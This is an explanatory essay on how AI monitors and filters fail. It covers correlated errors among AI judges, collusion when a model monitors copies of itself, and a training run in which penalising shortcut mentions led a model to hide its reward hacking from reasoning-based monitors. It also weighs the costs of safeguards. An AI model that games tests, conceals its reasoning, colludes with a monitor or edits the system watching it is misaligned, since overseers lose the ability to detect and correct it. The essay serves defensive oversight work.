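### Shared errors among AI judges

Choosing a filter from a different company may help less than it seems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference answers. Three of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were leading models from different companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the items, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

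Two judges that are each wrong on 8% of cases would then both be wrong on about 5% of cases, instead of the 0.6% expected if their errors were independent. The second judge would be right on only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% for an independent judge.

Hossain and colleagues convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation of $\rho$,

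$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The correlation among the three leading models was 0.56, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller models with downloadable weights had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. An operator who counts ten AI judges' votes on an audit sample as ten independent opinions will therefore be too confident in the result.

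Running a second copy of the same filter adds even less. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same model with different random seeds, and their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. Adding the second judge raised the equivalent number of independent judges by only 0.11.

Part of the overlap among the best models may come from faulty reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, every good judge will disagree with it, and the test will count that as a shared error. Suppose 3% of the reference answers were wrong and each judge made independent mistakes on 5% of items. The judges would appear to err together about five times as often as chance predicts. Hossain and colleagues showed that random label errors barely changed their results for the ten smaller judges, but those judges were wrong so often that a few bad labels made little difference.

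Findings also conflict on whether models from the same developer share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap between models with the same developer or base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' newer test, leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors, and Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

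Even a different type of AI system may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a separate kind of AI judge, on marking work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, and cascading cases from one kind of judge to the other brought only small gains. Human raters also disagreed about some of the cases, so the AI judges may not have been at fault every time.

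Human reviewers probably differ more from an AI filter than another AI model does, but they can still share its blind spots. Anthropic's testers, for instance, caught few of the dangerous commands that its filter missed. Improving the filter won't necessarily reduce this overlap. Amin and colleagues show, in a model of human and AI evidence, that the overlap stays about the same as the AI improves, provided the AI keeps drawing on the same pool of information. To reduce it, the operator has to give reviewers information from outside that pool, such as the user's account of what they wanted.

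### A model that monitors its own kind

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its most powerful models was monitoring its coding agents. A critic responded in a public discussion by asking whether that model would simply choose not to report itself if it began to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor accepted that collusion was a concern and said the company needed to watch for and measure it. The researcher still thought it made sense, on balance, to rely mainly on the most powerful models. OpenAI also checked each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

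The researcher's main reason was the kind of misbehaviour OpenAI had seen. Its agents were too eager to complete their tasks, or appear to, but didn't seem to care what happened afterwards. Such an agent might break a rule to finish its work, but a copy of the model assigned to find broken rules would have no obvious reason to protect it. On that evidence, using a weak monitor that might overlook harm was more dangerous than using a strong one that might conceal it.

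This argument is reasonable but partly circular. OpenAI said it hadn't found any scheming among its agents, but much of the evidence came from the monitor, and a monitor that concealed scheming would have produced the same finding. Employees' reports and the older monitors offer some independent support, though both may miss subtle cases.

Models older than the monitored one are also only partly independent of it, because they may share training data and methods. They can't have learned by imitating it, though. Another participant pointed out that developers often train small, inexpensive models to imitate a larger one, so a small version of the newest model might inherit its faults.

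The researcher also expected to see any plan to evade the monitor in the agent's chain of thought, because OpenAI's models seemed unable to control what they wrote there. This defence has since weakened. In its safety report, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a paper asking developers to report such changes.

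Other companies' models may have more control over their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than all current models on a test of this ability. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test didn't exist yet. Researchers have also found in controlled tests that some AI models can deliberately evade monitoring.

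### Losing information without collusion

Training can hide misbehaviour from a monitor even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. AI models sometimes learn to take shortcuts, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's safety work on its new model.

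During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

In a similar run without the penalty on the model's reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. Training had reinforced whatever avoided the penalty, including leaving out the incriminating words. The model needn't have intended to hide anything, and no monitor cooperated with it.

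A filter that read only the reasoning would have missed at least 11.2% of the shortcuts at first and at least 36.4% later. Its flags would have become rarer while the problem grew. The run was small, and the share missed might differ in a larger model, but the same thing could happen to any filter whose flags a company uses as a training penalty. The company would then need a separate check that plays no part in training to find out whether the model had stopped misbehaving or only stopped setting off the filter.

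### What the safeguards cost

Operators can add a monitor of different origin, have people check random outputs that bypass the filter, or give control of the thresholds to a separate team. These measures protect against different failures, and their costs vary widely:

| Safeguard | Most useful against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor of different origin | Leniency and some shared errors | Computing power and extra false alarms |
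| Random human checks | Repeated failures of any kind | Reviewers' time |
| Separate control of thresholds | Pressure from people who want fewer flags | Slower changes |

A monitor from a different source helps most when it is quite unlike the main filter, but it may also be less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller models. Their figures imply that a smaller model, although right only 66% of the time overall, would be right in about 55% of the cases a leading model gets wrong, compared with about 40% for a second leading model.

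However, the smaller model would also dispute about a third of the leading model's correct verdicts, compared with less than 4% for a second leading model. If every disagreement went to a person, the queue could become unmanageable. Adding the smaller models to a vote didn't reliably improve accuracy. On one set of items, the three leading models were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. On another set, which tested judgements about safety, the mixed group was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading models.

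The second monitor also needs to send its flags directly to a reviewer. If the main filter can dismiss those flags, it remains a single point of failure. A second system as large as OpenAI's current one would double the computing power used for monitoring, while a few small models would add much less.

The filter can't influence which cases people see in random human checks, as long as separate software draws the cases from the original record. These checks are an audit sample that can also find cases the filter recognised and withheld. In the example above, the filter withheld 60 harmful outputs out of a million. Checking a random 1% would take 10,000 reviews, or about 83 hours at 30 seconds each, and would have a 45% chance of including at least one of the 60. Over four such batches, the chance would rise to 91%.

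A 5% check would have a 95% chance of including at least one withheld case in a single batch, but would take more than 400 hours. Whatever share is checked, the reviewer would still have to recognise the harm. Random checks are therefore reasonably good at exposing a filter that regularly withholds cases, but offer little protection against a filter that withholds only one, which a 1% check has a 99% chance of missing.

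Planting known harmful cases takes less work, provided the filter can't tell them from real ones. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar theoretical contract, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the supervisor reports it. If a filter escalates a planted case when it comes from an unrelated model but not when it comes from a copy of itself, the operator has evidence of leniency or collusion that a random sample would rarely provide.

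A product team that gets complaints about blocked commands has a reason to raise the threshold, much as the factories in Gujarat had a reason to choose lenient auditors. The operator can give another team control of the threshold, record every change and repeat the tests for misses before a change takes effect. Separate control takes almost no computing power or review time, but these steps delay fixes to a filter that blocks too much.

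With a filter such as Claude Code's, the separate team also has to control the wording of the instructions and the list of exceptions. It should control the filter's code too, especially at companies that use coding agents on their own software, so that an agent can't change the system that monitors it.
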